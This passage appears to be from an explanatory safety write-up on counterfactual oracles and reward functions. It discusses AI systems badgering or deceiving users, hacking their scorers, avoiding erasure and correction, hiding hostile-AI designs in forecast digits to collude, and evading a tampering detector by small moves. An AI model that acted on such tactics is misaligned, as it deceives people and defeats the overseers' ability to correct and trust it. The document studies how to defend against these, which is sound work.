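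A few erased episodes may be enough to correct the mistake. In this example, every pre-trained forecast is 1.75 times too high. A system that applies the same correction to every company would need only one erased episode to learn it, while a system that learns each company's correction separately might need at least one for each of the 26 companies. Pre-training can teach an oracle whatever stays the same whether or not people read its answers, but the oracle still needs erased episodes to learn how reading them changes the outcome.

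## Where does influence over people survive?

Designers can use erased episodes, or simulations of a default policy, to prevent an AI from raising its score by changing the feedback behind that score. The AI may still influence people for other reasons, or without having any reason to.

### Pressing people for information

A counterfactual agent gains from knowing what people would have said, and a polite question isn't always the best way to find out. In the variant of the grid where the user might collect either diamonds or rocks, an agent that knows which averages 1.5 per step, and an agent that guesses averages 0. If its information is right with probability *q*, the average is

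3*q* − 1.5

Suppose a polite question gets a true answer 80% of the time, while badgering the user gets one every time. The polite question averages 0.9 points per step and badgering averages 1.5, so badgering earns 60 more points over 100 steps.

The agent would hold back if the imagined reward function subtracted more than 60 points for badgering. But the default policy only walks over to the user and waits, so the imagined history contains no badgering and no complaints about it. This leaves the same gap in the reward function as with vinegar on marble.

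An agent whose learning is uninfluenceable can't choose its reward function, but it may still speed up its learning by means that people would hate, such as the forceful interrogation that Everitt and colleagues warn about.

A false confession is useless to the agent, so it gains nothing from pressure that makes people say whatever will end the questioning. It would gain much more from hidden microphones or a drug that makes people candid. Designers can impose a fixed penalty per question or restrict the agent to channels that the user has opened, but they then have to foresee the method, and the penalty has to exceed the value of the information. A large enough penalty is easiest to set when the agent already knows its user well, since at *q* = 0.95 certainty would add only 0.15 per step.

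### When the assumptions fail

Claim 5 rules out other motives for influencing the actual reward function only if that function is private, uninformative and state-based. All three conditions can fail in an ordinary home.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate a failure of privacy with an agent that changes its function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose a robot's app shows the owner its current weights, and she lets it tidy her study alone once she sees a high weight on asking before it throws anything away. The robot is scored by the imagined function, which may reward a tidy study. If it does, the robot gains by getting the displayed weight raised, even if it doesn't intend to ask before throwing away her papers.

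Hiding the weights would restore privacy, but people have good reasons to inspect them. The app could instead show the imagined function, which the robot actually uses and can't change. But the screen would show only an estimate of that function, and the robot might gain by distorting it.

The actual function may also be informative about the world, as with the empty sink. A robot might raise its own weight on loud music to see how soon its owner resets it. If she does so within a minute, she is at home and paying attention. A motion sensor that gave the robot the same information would remove this motive for changing the weight, but would increase surveillance.

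The owner's comments can undermine the state-based assumption. If she often says she likes it when the robot listens to her, the learning program may learn to rate a recently corrected robot highly. Her imagined feedback then rewards the robot for having a recently corrected reward function, and the robot can earn that reward by making mistakes on purpose so that she corrects it. Engineers could stop the reward function from reading the robot's settings, but corrections also affect the rest of the world, for example by pleasing the owner, and the function may reward those effects.

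### Fooling the scorer

A counterfactual oracle doesn't plan around a user's corrections, but its safety depends on the automatic scorer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the oracle can't manipulate this scorer. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects that this is a large assumption. The scorer is a physical device in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle's behaviour might affect the score it records. Turner thinks making the scorer hard to hack has the same problem as locking an AI in a box, because the system inside is still looking for ways to hurt people.

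Wei Dai replied that the risk seems much smaller when the scorer only measures how far a stored answer is from the label, but became less confident later in the discussion that this was enough.

One oracle might try to make its answer close to the label, and another might try to make the scoring machine record a small distance between the two. They behave identically, and so get the same scores, in every training episode where neither hacks the scorer. Even the first oracle could break out of its box and change the label, for instance by moving the share price towards its forecast. Dai concluded that people need an oracle that tries to be accurate while ignoring any power it has over the label, and that this is a rather unnatural kind of agent for training to produce.

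Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't optimise for hacking the scorer. Gradient descent adjusts a network's settings step by step to reduce its error on the training examples. He considered Turner's worry a matter of inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system pursues the goal its designers trained it on. He accepted that an oracle that hacked the scorer would stop receiving corrections, because its recorded error would be zero.

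A counterfactual reward function has a similar weakness, because the agent's score depends on information about the actual world as well as on imagined feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with that information as a separate problem. In one of their grids, the agent can see only four squares, and a special tile puts a picture of a diamond over one of them. The highest-scoring plan is to cover all four with pictures and then walk to the goal area. Replacing the actual reward weights with imagined ones wouldn't help, because diamonds earn reward under both sets.

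If the agent learns about the world by asking people, it can still gain reward by deceiving them. Suppose the imagined reward function gives a point for a clean bathroom, and the robot finds out whether the bathroom is clean from a guest's report. The robot can't change how much a clean bathroom is worth, but it can get the point for a dirty one by convincing the guest that the stains are part of the tile.

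Everitt and colleagues take one remedy from earlier work by Bill Hibbard: scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observations. An agent that remembers sticking a picture of a diamond over its camera doesn't believe it has found one. This works if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to damage the model that produces them. Everitt and colleagues also consider isolating or encrypting the scoring process, but they expect a sufficiently capable agent to get around most such defences.

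### When an oracle would rather be read

Armstrong and O'Rourke usually score the oracle by the negative of its squared error, which is never above zero. When someone reads the oracle's answer, the reward is exactly zero. A reward-maximizing oracle would therefore have an incentive to avoid having its answer erased.

In the example where a share price will be 80 or 120 with equal probability, the honest forecast of 100 has an expected score of −400 in an erased episode. If the draw erases 1% of episodes, the expected reward is −4. Any other forecast does worse, so the oracle still answers 100. Erasure lowers the oracle's expected reward, but its incentive to avoid erasure does no harm as long as nothing it does can affect the draw.

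If the answer can change the chance of erasure, a negative expected score gives the oracle a reason to make erasure less likely.

Operators might create this problem by trying to be careful. Suppose they think serious flood warnings are too important to hide, so they have a program exempt every forecast of more than 300 deaths from the draw. A forecast of 301 deaths then guarantees a reward of zero, while any lower forecast risks a negative score. The oracle therefore forecasts more than 300 deaths every day, and people read every forecast.

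Adding a large constant to the score reverses the incentive by making erasure valuable. An oracle that expects 400 deaths then forecasts 300 to stay in the draw for erasure. No single constant would make the oracle indifferent to erasure on every question, because some outcomes are easier to predict than others.

The draw therefore must not depend on the answer or on anything else the oracle controls. For example, if the random number depends on exactly when the oracle finishes, the oracle may be able to influence the draw in its favor by choosing when to finish.

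A system without a reward has no such preference. Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a plain sequence predictor, which learns to continue a series of observations, could keep the counterfactual part without one. Ordinary supervised learning on erased episodes is also unaffected by the sign, since adding a constant to every error doesn't change the direction of the corrections. Even so, a system that happened to avoid erasure would also avoid correction, so the habit could persist.

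### Two oracles and one company

So far only one oracle has made forecasts. In the experiment with 26 companies, a company's profit is F if nobody reads a forecast and 0.7F + 0.6*a* if people read a forecast of *a*. An oracle trained on erased episodes learns to answer F.

Now suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the same company, and investors react to either firm's forecast in the same way. Each firm erases 1% of its answers, using its own random draw. When one firm erases its answer, the other firm publishes one 99% of the time. Only 1% of the oracle's training episodes show the company undisturbed. If both oracles settle on the same forecast *a*, then

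*a* = 0.01F + 0.99 × (0.7F + 0.6*a*)

so 0.406*a* = 0.703F, and *a* is about 1.73F. The self-confirming forecast is 1.75F, so almost nothing remains of the protection that each firm paid for.

The oracles don't have to communicate or want this to happen. Suppose the company would earn 6 undisturbed and both oracles begin by forecasting 6. Each then trains on episodes that mostly contain the other's published 6, and moves to about 7.8. Training on those forecasts moves them to 8.8, then 9.5, and eventually to 10.4. Erasing more often helps only slowly:

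| Share of answers each firm erases | Forecast for a company that would earn 6 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10.4 |
| 10% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 100% | 6.0 |

Hudson and Treutlein describe the same process in an example where OpenAI and DeepMind each ask an oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if people could see the other oracle's answer but not its own. The only forecasts that neither oracle would revise are ones that come true when published.

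This also brings back the choice between self-confirming forecasts. In the bank run example, suppose the chance of a run is 10% if nobody publishes a forecast. A lone counterfactual oracle forecasts 10%. If two newspapers each use such an oracle, and both oracles start at 90%, they settle at about 88% and savers have good reason to panic. Neither oracle gains by frightening savers, but each learns from episodes in which the other's forecast has already frightened them.

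A shared random draw solves the problem in the company example. If the firms always erase their answers together, no forecast is public in any training episode, and both oracles learn F. But the firms have to agree on the draw and stick to it. A third firm that stays out can spoil the training of the other two if investors pay attention to its forecasts. With a shared draw, everyone also goes without a forecast at the same time.

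Hudson and Treutlein consider having the oracle predict a world with no oracles. Nobody knows how to collect training episodes from such a world, and it would differ from ours in many other ways. The definition of an oracle is also unclear, because trading programs and human rumours can produce self-confirming predictions too. They suggest instead having the oracle predict a world where a much simpler oracle, with fixed probabilities, answers in its place. That world would be closer to the real one, and the simple oracle can't adjust its forecast to reach a fixed point. Somebody still has to choose the simple oracle, and the real oracle must not influence that choice.

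### Asking again

Operators who badly want an answer may do similar damage by themselves. If the draw erases the first oracle's answer, they can ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle would then learn what happens when its own answer is hidden but the second oracle's is usually public, while people want to know what would happen if neither answer were public. So Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle after an erasure.

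Suppose the operators ask the second oracle only after an erasure, and don't ask anyone else if its answer is erased too. The second oracle correctly learns to answer F. The first trains on episodes in which people read that F 99% of the time, so it learns

0.01F + 0.99 × 1.3F = 1.297F

For the company that would earn 6, it forecasts about 7.8. If the operators instead keep asking the same oracle until one of its answers is not erased, every training episode ends with a published forecast, and the oracle learns 1.75F.

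A ban on repeating the question is hard to enforce. Hudson and Treutlein expect people to rephrase a question or break it into parts. If a forecast of the company's profit is hidden, for example, investors can still infer much of it from a forecast of the share price. The operators may not notice that the two questions are related.

They could tell the oracle to assume that the draw will erase every repeat as well. With three attempts and a 1% erasure rate, all three are erased only once in a million times, so the oracle would have almost nothing to learn from. Its answers would also be about a world in which people keep asking, get no reply and grow increasingly frustrated. Asking fewer follow-up questions is a better remedy.

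### Answers that people read last year

An erasure hides only the current answer. By then people may have read thousands of earlier answers, and those still influence them during the erased episode.

Suppose half of a published forecast's effect on profits lasts for one more year. If the oracle's answer is erased the following year, the company earns 0.85F + 0.3*a* instead of F. Training then settles at about 1.21F, or 7.3 for the company that would have earned 6. Last year's forecast affects the result in the same way as the other firm's oracle, but a shared draw can't remove this effect because people have already read the forecast.

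The same applies when the label is human work. Dai's oracle for forum posts learns in erased periods from what members write without its help. After five years, the members have spent most of their time reading predicted posts, so the oracle's earlier predictions have probably influenced the writing it learns from.

This drift can occur even when the oracle has no incentive to influence people. An oracle that aims only at its current score has none, because it can't change what people read last year. But "nobody reads the answer" comes to describe a world that the oracle's earlier answers have heavily influenced. Operators could keep some people away from its answers for years and score it by how they react, but a group kept apart that long may no longer resemble everyone else. A counterfactual reward function avoids the drift by restarting its imagined history from the first day, but its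 feedback then no longer fits the actual house.

### Caring about later episodes

Drift becomes more dangerous if the oracle pursues it. The reward covers a single episode, but a trained system may have learned goals that extend beyond that episode.

Suppose the oracle can distort a forecast by 10. If the draw erases the answer, the distortion adds 100 to its squared error, so at an erasure rate of 1% the expected increase is 1. But if people read the answer, their reaction calms the market and lowers the expected squared error on each of the next 1,000 questions by 20. About ten of those questions will be erased, so with a 99% chance that people read the first answer, the distortion reduces later error by roughly 198 on average. An oracle that counts only the current episode therefore answers honestly, while one that counts all the episodes distorts the forecast.

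How an oracle adds up its scores affects what it has an incentive to make people do. Hudson and Treutlein point out that an oracle maximising its total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimising its total error would do best if nobody asked it anything again. Either could use its published answers to push people towards the future that gives it a better score, even though each answer is supposed to be about a world where nobody reads it.

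Influence can also survive because an erased episode takes time to finish. If the draw hides a January forecast of the April price, people may still read the oracle's February answers to other questions. If the oracle is still optimizing its January score, it can slant those answers to make the forecast come true.

Commenters under Dai's post debated at length whether training would produce such an oracle. One of them, Ofer, imagined an algorithm that scrambles the whole network after each failed episode and leaves it alone after each success. If it ran for long enough, the networks that lasted would be the ones that bring about their own future success. Christiano replied that such an algorithm optimises total performance, however its designers define an episode. He believed that most commonly used algorithms roughly converge on maximising reward within each episode. Ofer later agreed that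 his argument didn't seem to apply to common methods, though he thought it might still apply to evolutionary ones.

Dai argued that gradient descent should actively remove long-term aims. Each episode's update uses only that episode's error, so it should push against any parameter setting that accepts a larger error now for smaller ones later.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, distinguished two ways it could go wrong. Some methods directly reward long-term success. Population-based training, for example, runs many copies of a system and keeps the ones that do best. But long-term aims might also appear under ordinary training because systems that have them are simpler or easier to find. In reinforcement learning, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less until the episode ends. Hubinger thought an agent in the messy real world might naturally apply the same discounting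 beyond that artificial boundary.

Dai wasn't convinced that this would happen to an oracle, which needn't have any steps within an episode. He expected training to gradually eliminate its concern for later episodes. But he also thought a trained system could acquire the wrong goal in so many ways that researchers should try to solve the general problem instead of blocking the failures one at a time.

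The random draw gives some protection here, since a consistent distortion of 10 in the forecasts will show up in erased episodes and training will correct it. But training hardly discourages very small distortions, because changing a forecast by 0.000001 adds only a trillionth to the squared error. Rare distortions may escape too. If an oracle only ever gives one disastrous answer, there is a 99% chance that people read it before training can correct it.

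### Coordination without communication

Those tiny distortions are enough to carry a message. Armstrong argues that two counterfactual oracles could use them to help each other, even if they cannot communicate and each cares only about its current episode.

Suppose each oracle's score runs from 0 to 1, and an honest forecast of a hard question averages 0.5. Each firm independently erases 1% of answers. Either oracle could hide a design for a hostile AI in the last digits of its forecast. If people read the forecast, find the design and build the AI, that AI can take control of whatever the other oracle is predicting and make that oracle's forecast exactly right.

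If both oracles are honest, each expects 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. If both plant a design, then whenever one oracle is erased, people nearly always read the other's. Each now expects

0.01 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.00995

which is almost double.

Planting its own design directly helps only the other oracle, because people read that design only in episodes where the oracle that planted it earns nothing. Whether an oracle plants its design depends on how it reasons about a system like itself. An oracle that follows causal decision theory judges an action by its effects and treats what others do as given, so it stays honest. An oracle that follows functional decision theory chooses as though it were deciding for every system that runs the same reasoning. It compares "we both plant" with "we both stay honest", and plants the design.

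Training every oracle to reason causally would break the deal, but Armstrong doesn't think one firm can protect itself by doing this alone. The hostile AI can look up the erased answer of the oracle it is supposed to reward and arrange the outcome so that only an answer containing a design scores well. If the other firm's oracle is certain to plant a design, a causal oracle does best by planting one too. An oracle that uses functional decision theory can therefore draw a causal one into the deal by committing first, as long as each can predict the other.

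Armstrong's remedy combines the two theories. The oracle first works out what the world would be like if its reasoning, and every copy of that reasoning, produced a fixed default answer, such as an honest forecast. It then treats that world as given and picks the answer with the best effects. The other oracle has no reason to plant a design for a partner if that partner always answers honestly. The first oracle assumes this, so it has no reason to plant one either.

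Under this decision rule, the oracle reasons as if others were responding to its default answer, when they may be responding to the real one, so it can misjudge what they will do. Armstrong accepts this drawback in exchange for an oracle that refuses every deal. He also warns that this is a bad rule for an AI with wider responsibilities. An AI that used it would cheat a copy of itself even where both would gain from cooperating, and it would have reason to build a successor that reasons differently. Another oracle might pretend that it was always going to plant its design, so that the first oracle takes this as a fact about the world.

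Ofer objected that the rule works only if the oracle knows which oracle it is, and a trained model's inputs could in principle come from a distant superintelligence that is simulating it. One reply was that the oracle should give such possibilities no weight at all. But engineers would have to build that in before training. Adding a sentence to the question wouldn't work, because a simulated question could contain the same sentence.

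It is also unclear how to train an oracle to use a particular decision theory. Hudson and Treutlein hope that training usually produces causal reasoning. They concede that a clever oracle that doesn't reason causally would give the same answers in training as one that does, and behave differently only later, when that benefited it.

A future AI could take the place of the second oracle. Suppose an oracle is forecasting a price two days ahead, and a hostile AI will seize power tomorrow. That AI could set the price to match the oracle's erased forecast, provided the forecast contained a message that would have led people to launch the AI sooner. The AI would be rewarding the oracle for help it never actually received, because the message stayed hidden. But the oracle needs only ordinary causal reasoning to see that including the message would improve its score.

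An earlier oracle, whose forecast covers the day of the earlier launch, could make the same bargain, and so could the oracles before it. Armstrong proposed breaking this chain by agreeing on a date that no oracle's forecast period may include. He also suggested scoring an oracle only when the draw has erased every other oracle's answer during its forecast period, or limiting forecasts to a few minutes ahead.

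All of this is theoretical, and it requires oracles that can predict each other's reasoning and people who find a hidden design and act on it. The simpler defences don't depend on settling any question in decision theory. A shared draw removes the episodes in which one oracle is erased while people read the other, the only ones in which the oracles benefit from their deal. Rounding every forecast to the nearest whole number removes the extra digits that could hide a design.

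Dai's post describes a simpler danger that involves no bargain. An oracle may predict, perhaps correctly, that a hostile AI or government will take over the source of its training labels. The highest-scoring answer is then whatever the new owners will reward, which may be bad for the people asking.

### Influence that earns nothing

Even if designers closed all these routes, people would still read the answers and live with the agent. For example, publishing the forecast of 6 raises the company's profit to 7.8. The oracle gains nothing from the increase, but the forecast still changes investors' minds.

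The forum post *counterfactual control incentives* criticises the idea of reading incentives off a diagram. In the comments, researchers who work on the idea agree that an agent with no incentive to control something may still influence it as a side effect of pursuing its real objective. Even if a causal influence diagram shows that an agent has no reason to change somebody's opinions, the agent may still change them.

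A household robot with a counterfactual reward function might cook dinner every night because its owner would have wanted that under the default policy. After three years, she has forgotten how to cook, and she may have stopped inviting the friends who used to help. The robot's score never depended on her cooking skills, so the robot had no incentive to weaken or protect them. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work, but they suggest that an agent unsure of its future reward function may be more careful, since it has to keep several possible goals within reach. However, those goals are the ones the owner might have expressed in the imagined history, in which she still cooks.

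A counterfactual reward function can also directly reward influence over people, as the fixed reward for a teacher's smiles does. If the imagined feedback favours a calm house, the robot may hide its owner's letters to keep her calm.

An oracle's unrewarded influence depends mostly on what people ask it. A shop can ask which of 50 advertisements would sell the most, and promise that whenever the answer is randomly erased, it will run one of the advertisements at random and count the sales. The oracle answers honestly and has no stake in who buys what, but the shop uses the answer to influence its customers.

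## How does the design compare with other protections, and has it been tried on trained systems?

Everitt and colleagues compare the counterfactual reward function with two ways to protect feedback that don't require a default policy. In the first, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. In the second, it treats people's feedback as evidence about the fixed reward function the user actually has in mind.

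All three designs remove the arrow from the implemented reward function, Θ₂, to the reward, R₂. The longer path, through the agent's own later actions, may remain. That path gives the agent a reason to interfere with correction if its later actions will serve a different goal from its earlier ones, but not if they will serve the same goal.

### Sticking to the current reward function

In 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite their own code, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that such a program judge its plans by its current reward function. The program applies that function to everything it expects to happen, including events after the function has been replaced.

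Two agents can follow this rule and behave in opposite ways. One predicts how a correction will change its later actions. On the grid, its initial weights reward rocks and penalise diamonds, and it predicts that it would gather diamonds after visiting the user. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the weights alone and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that if the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based, the only instrumental goal this agent can have for the function is to preserve it.

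The other agent ignores future corrections when it plans, like a counterfactual agent whose user has fallen back on the actual reward function. This removes the longer path too, so the agent has no reason even to make its reward function more informative, which is a stronger guarantee than Claim 5. The guarantee also holds when the function is informative, because the agent plans as if it will never look at later versions.

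The drawback is the lack of foresight that lets a robot take the neighbour's ladder until somebody complains.

### Learning what the user wants

The remaining kind of agent, a direct learner, tries to maximise the intended reward function, Θ*, which it can't change. The best-known example is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The user's comments can help the agent only by telling it about Θ*, so it has an incentive to get the most informative comments it can. On the grid, it visits the user as soon as it can and then gathers whatever the user wants.

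Everitt and colleagues make the same three assumptions about the comments as they make elsewhere about the reward function. The designers must also write the likelihood, which is the rule for how people comment. A mistake in this rule can make the agent ignore a correction.

For example, suppose the agent starts out 90% sure that the user wants rocks, and the user asks for diamonds. If the designers have said that users name the right object 80% of the time, the probability of diamonds rises to

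(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

so the agent carries on collecting rocks. If the designers had put the figure at 99%, the probability would have risen to 0.92, and the agent would have switched to diamonds.

| Design | Arrows removed | Assumptions | Anticipates corrections? | Accepts corrections? | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, planning around changes | Θ₂ → R₂ | Private, uninformative, state-based | Yes | No, it tries to prevent them | Avoids the user, gathers rocks |
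| Current reward function, ignoring changes | Θ₂ → R₂ and Θ₂ → A₂ | Private, state-based | No | Yes | Gathers diamonds |
| Intended reward function | From the user's comments to the reward | The same three, applied to comments, and a correct account of how people comment | Yes | If it finds them informative | Visits the user, gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual reward function | Θ₂ → R₂ | Private, uninformative, state-based, and a user whose feedback it can predict | Yes | If the user would also have made them under the default policy | Gathers diamonds |

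The designs respond very differently to an owner's honest complaint about vinegar on her marble worktop. A robot that protects its current reward function has a reason to use the vinegar while she is out. A robot that ignores future changes to its reward function uses the vinegar until she complains, then stops. A direct learner may ask about the marble first, and treats a complaint as evidence of what she wants. The counterfactual robot may keep using the vinegar even after she complains.

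The counterfactual design does better when the robot has distorted the feedback. Suppose the robot accidentally flatters its owner, and she becomes too generous with her praise. A robot that follows its latest reward function now follows a worse one. A direct learner can discount the praise only if its designers specified how flattery changes people's feedback. The counterfactual robot can treat the praise as evidence, but its reward still depends on what she would have said without the flattery.

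### Ignoring some effects of an action

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) fits most of these designs into one scheme. The designers first identify the "delicate" parts of the world, which are hard to write a good reward for and easy for an agent to manipulate, such as a person's political views or the code of the reward function. The agent then scores each action by the reward that would follow if the delicate parts developed as they would have under a default action, while everything else responded to the action being scored.

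The counterfactual reward function is a special case in which the reward function is the delicate part and a default policy determines how it develops. Freezing the reward function instead gives the design that judges plans by the current function and ignores changes to it.

In Farquhar and colleagues' general scheme, the default policy restarts from the present state at each decision. Restarting can let flattery on Monday raise the reward on Tuesday, but they avoid this by using a single imagined future to score everything that follows a decision. On Monday, the agent calculates Tuesday's reward as if it had not flattered anyone, so it has no reason to influence its owner through flattery. Any influence it does have still lasts, because Tuesday's imagined future starts from an owner who has been listening to flattery.

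They illustrate the scheme with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes them and earns 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it fixed in the agent's calculations, pushing brings no benefit, so the agent takes the long route. When the researchers gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, its average score rose to 1.43 because it sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short route.

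### Recommenders with imagined preferences

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the scheme on a population of small neural networks that recommended ten types of article to ten types of simulated user. Users who clicked on an article became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever the networks showed them. Every ten steps, the training program copied the most successful networks over the least successful ones. This rewarded networks that had made their users' tastes more predictable.

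In the version closest to a counterfactual reward function, the researchers simulated how the users' preferences would have developed under random recommendations, then used those preferences to score the networks when deciding which ones to copy. A network could still gain by keeping users loyal, which the researchers considered legitimate, but it gained nothing by changing their tastes.

Over 100 runs, users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Holding preferences at their starting values or using a simple rule for how tastes develop worked almost as well. All three versions added less than 15% to the training time. But even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate networks caused more because they kept showing users topics they already liked. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only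 when unintended influence is mostly harmless.

This experiment comes close to using a fixed default policy, but the scorer had direct access to the users' simulated preferences, so it didn't have to infer what anyone would have said. The imagined preferences also affected only which networks were copied.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* addresses the further problem of estimating these shifts. Its simulated users also had changeable tastes, and some tastes made their clicks easier to predict. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning could therefore raise engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers trained another recommender on the sum of three equally weighted scores. Each score measured how well the recommended items suited a different set of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they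 would have developed under random recommendations.

These were the average totals over ten steps, when the researchers gave the training program access to the users' true behaviour:

| Preferences used for scoring | Ordinary recommender | Recommender trained on all three |
|---|---|---|
| The user's actual preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's starting preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
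| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender's choices scored well with the users it had changed, but slightly below zero with the imagined users. Training on all three scores reduced engagement by about 30% but greatly improved the other two scores.

The last row is in effect a counterfactual reward function with random recommendations as the default policy. But it made up only a third of the training objective. Another third came from the users' actual preferences, which the recommender could still influence, so the experiment can't show how well a recommender would do if trained on the counterfactual score alone.

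The researchers also trained a model of user behavior on 7,500 of 10,000 recorded interactions. A recommender trained on simulations from this model did almost as well as before, with a combined score of 15.52 instead of 16.05. The model also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated how well the ordinary recommender, which was manipulative, met the preferences users would have had under random recommendations. The estimated score was 2.05 and the true score was −1.09, so a designer who relied on the estimate alone would have thought the recommender served those preferences fairly well.

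### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

Another way to separate an action from its feedback is to ask people to rate a different action. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent draws two actions from its current policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to the rating.

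Suppose an agent can gather apples, which deserves a rating of 1, or push a block, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating the agent receives in that step. At first it does each half the time. If it is rated on the action it took, gathering gets 1 and pushing gets 10, so it learns to push. If it instead asks for a rating of an action drawn separately from the one it takes, the block is pushed in half of the steps whichever action it asks about. Gathering then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pushing 0 + 5 = 5, so it learns to gather.

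The general argument uses the policy gradient, a rule for changing a network's settings. Let π(k) be the probability of query k, δ(k) its true rating and c the amount that tampering adds. The symbol ∇log π(k) stands for the change in settings that makes k more likely. The average update is

𝔼[(δ(k) + c) × ∇log π(k)] = 𝔼[δ(k) × ∇log π(k)] + 𝔼[c] × 𝔼[∇log π(k)]

The last factor is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so a bonus shared by every query doesn't push the policy in any direction. Splitting c from the query this way is valid only because the agent draws the query independently of the action that caused the tampering.

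Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the latest feedback, and the agent could move the blocks. A network trained earlier on the true rewards served as the supervisor and did not penalise tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards, shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
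| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval of a separate action (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the bottom row had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a rough measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The best version of decoupled approval matched that rate.

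Most of the improvement came before the researchers separated the two actions. Approval already takes long-term consequences into account, so these agents consider only their immediate rating. They had no reason to travel to the blocks to tamper later, though they did tamper when their usual route passed them. Separate queries removed much of the remaining tampering.

The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained with. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

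Decoupled approval takes its queries from the agent's current policy rather than a fixed default policy, and the supervisor rates them in the actual world, where the agent may already have changed the supervisor. The proof also requires tampering to affect all ratings equally. In the apple example, suppose pushing the block raised only the ratings for pushing. Pushing would then average 5 and gathering 1, so the agent would learn to push. But if the agent pushed the block less than 10% of the time, it would still learn to gather. Uesato and colleagues suspect the method may often work for this reason even when their assumption fails, but they haven't proved it.

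Tampering with people seems especially likely to break the assumption. A chatbot that convinces its user that flattery is kindness raises the ratings for flattery much more than the ratings for criticism. The supervisor must also be able to judge the long-term effects of actions that nobody has taken. A trained network could do this for apples, but a person may find it difficult.

### Language models and hindsight

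Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a different remedy on language models. When people rate advice straight away, they must guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can influence the guess. A shop assistant that exaggerates a television's features may get a good rating from a customer who later regrets buying it. The researchers therefore simulated the outcome of the purchase before asking for the rating.

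They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, as assistants for shopping, choosing restaurants and choosing courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and the outcomes. In the shopping task, the assistant could see a full table of three products, while customers had to ask about the features they needed. A customer's true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, if the cheapest suitable television cost $600 and the customer paid $800, the benefit was 0.75.

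When Llama-2-7B learned from immediate ratings in the shopping task, satisfaction rose throughout training while true benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the model told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When ratings were given after a simulated outcome, satisfaction and true benefit both rose, and the model said that no television met the requirement. Liang and colleagues also report that the method improved both measures in a study with human participants.

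The method prevents the assistant's words from influencing the rating through the customer's expectations. The program that simulates the outcome doesn't have to see the conversation, so exaggeration can't make a television work better in the simulation. Even if the simulator is sometimes wrong, the assistant can't use its words to make the errors more favourable.

However, the customers still read the advice, act on it and then rate it, so no rating comes from an unread answer or a conversation under a default policy. The method therefore protects against misleading people about outcomes, but not against changing what they want. If an assistant persuaded a customer that nobody needs 8K, the customer might be just as pleased in hindsight with a cheaper television. A counterfactual reward function would judge the purchase by what the customer would have wanted without that conversation.

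### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments trained a large model on a counterfactual reward function. The recommender experiments used small systems and simulated users, and the language-model experiment used no default policy. The counterfactual oracle trial used a very small network and 26 fictional companies.

The experiments therefore don't show whether a learned estimate of hypothetical feedback would remain reliable while a capable agent searched for its errors. They also don't show whether a large model could learn enough from feedback under a default policy about behaviour that the policy never produces.

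Researchers could test both with the simulated therapy users from Williams and colleagues' experiment. They could copy each user before the first message, let a fixed default model talk to one copy and let the model in training talk to the other. A reward function learned from the first copy's ratings would then score the second conversation. If the theory is right, the trained model should try less hard to win over hesitant users. But it may still encourage gamblers who wanted encouragement from the start.
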